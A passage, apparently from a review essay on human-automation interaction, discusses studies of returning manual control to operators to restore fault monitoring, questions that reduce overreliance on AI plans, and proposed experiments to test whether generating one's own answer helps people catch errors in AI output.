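Zhi and colleagues also found that advice can correct a one-sided first answer. They measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. Among people given 30 minutes, the average difference was 4.41 for those who never had the chatbot and 3.42 for those who got it only toward the end, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added arguments for it once they could use the chatbot.

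### Taking back the controls

Another remedy is to return the task to the operator occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using nearly the same flight tasks as the earlier gauge experiments, in which people had to catch the faults that software missed. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many faults did so. For a third group, the software watched the gauges throughout.

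*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) reports detection rates from an experiment with the same design and 18 participants who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 per cent of the faults the software missed. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that could take over the gauges caught about 62 per cent, even though the software was monitoring the gauges again. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period.

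After the manual period, detection stayed better for the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, but the benefit tended to fade. In a further experiment, participants took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, and the improvement lasted longer.

The generation effect doesn't explain this result well, because the faults were again in plain view. The manual period may have renewed participants' attention or taught them how often faults occurred. It may also have restored the habit of responding, as Farrell and Lewandowsky's model suggests. Experimenters could separate these explanations by having another group watch the gauges closely for ten minutes without operating them, and a third group take a ten-minute break.

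It is also unclear whether manual control would improve air traffic controllers' situation awareness. A controller who directed traffic manually for ten minutes might watch more carefully for the next half hour. But most of those aircraft would have left the sector by then, so remembering decisions about them would help little with later arrivals such as Flights 218 and 640.

Switching too often may harm performance. Morrison includes preliminary results from people who switched a tracking task to automatic control between three and ten times in 20 minutes. They performed worse with more switches, although the decline seemed smaller when they chose when to switch. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, however, students who could press a button to automate tracking for ten seconds did worse on another task and reported a higher workload than students who received the same switches without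 choosing them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) also warns that the drawbacks of each handover make repeated switching a problematic long-term strategy.

### Questions about the machine's plan

A prompt can also ask people to explain a machine's plan or predict its results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested such prompts with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

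The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds seemed no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

These results fit poorly with simple versions of both explanations. If producing any answer or being reminded to look at the plan were enough, both kinds of question should have worked about equally well. What people think about seems to matter, which is closer to a depth-of-processing explanation. But the experiment measured reliance on the AI, not memory, and people might remember a plan better after a "what if" question even if they accept it just as readily.

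*AI Watchdog* cites another result that counts against generation. Showing people part of an AI's solution made them less likely to rely on wrong answers than giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. If people benefited mainly from filling in the missing steps, the partial solution should have worked better. The complete solution may have been easier to check. In five other studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

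A useful "what if" question for a controller might be "What would happen if the software did not turn Flight 640?" Flight 218 would descend through Flight 640's altitude, which the controller needs to know if the software stops. An experimenter could ask one group this question and only highlight the two aircraft for another. If both groups then knew equally well which aircraft were in conflict, drawing attention to the aircraft would be enough.

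### How to isolate generation

To isolate the effect of generating an answer, experimenters would need to compare people who produce an answer with people who study a supplied one for the same time. Slamecka and Graf did this with word pairs, allowing four seconds per card. None of the experiments with AI described here makes this comparison. Buçinca and colleagues' waiting group had no answer to study. Zhi and colleagues varied when people could use the chatbot and how long they had for the task, but not whether they produced an answer or studied a supplied one.

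The shop's payment code would suit a test of this. Before seeing the AI's 300 lines, one group of programmers would have two minutes to write down how the bank should recognise a repeated payment. Each programmer in a second group would spend two minutes studying an answer from someone in the first, so both groups would have the same answers to compare with line 40. A third group would spend two minutes on a question about the shop's requirements that did not ask for a solution.

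If the first group found the double charge more often than the second, producing the answer would itself have helped. If the first two groups did equally well and the third did worse, the benefit would come from having an answer to compare with the code. If all three did equally well, and better than programmers who went straight to the code, thinking about the requirements would be enough. The experimenter should also test what the programmers remember a week later, since finding a visible fault depends little on memory.
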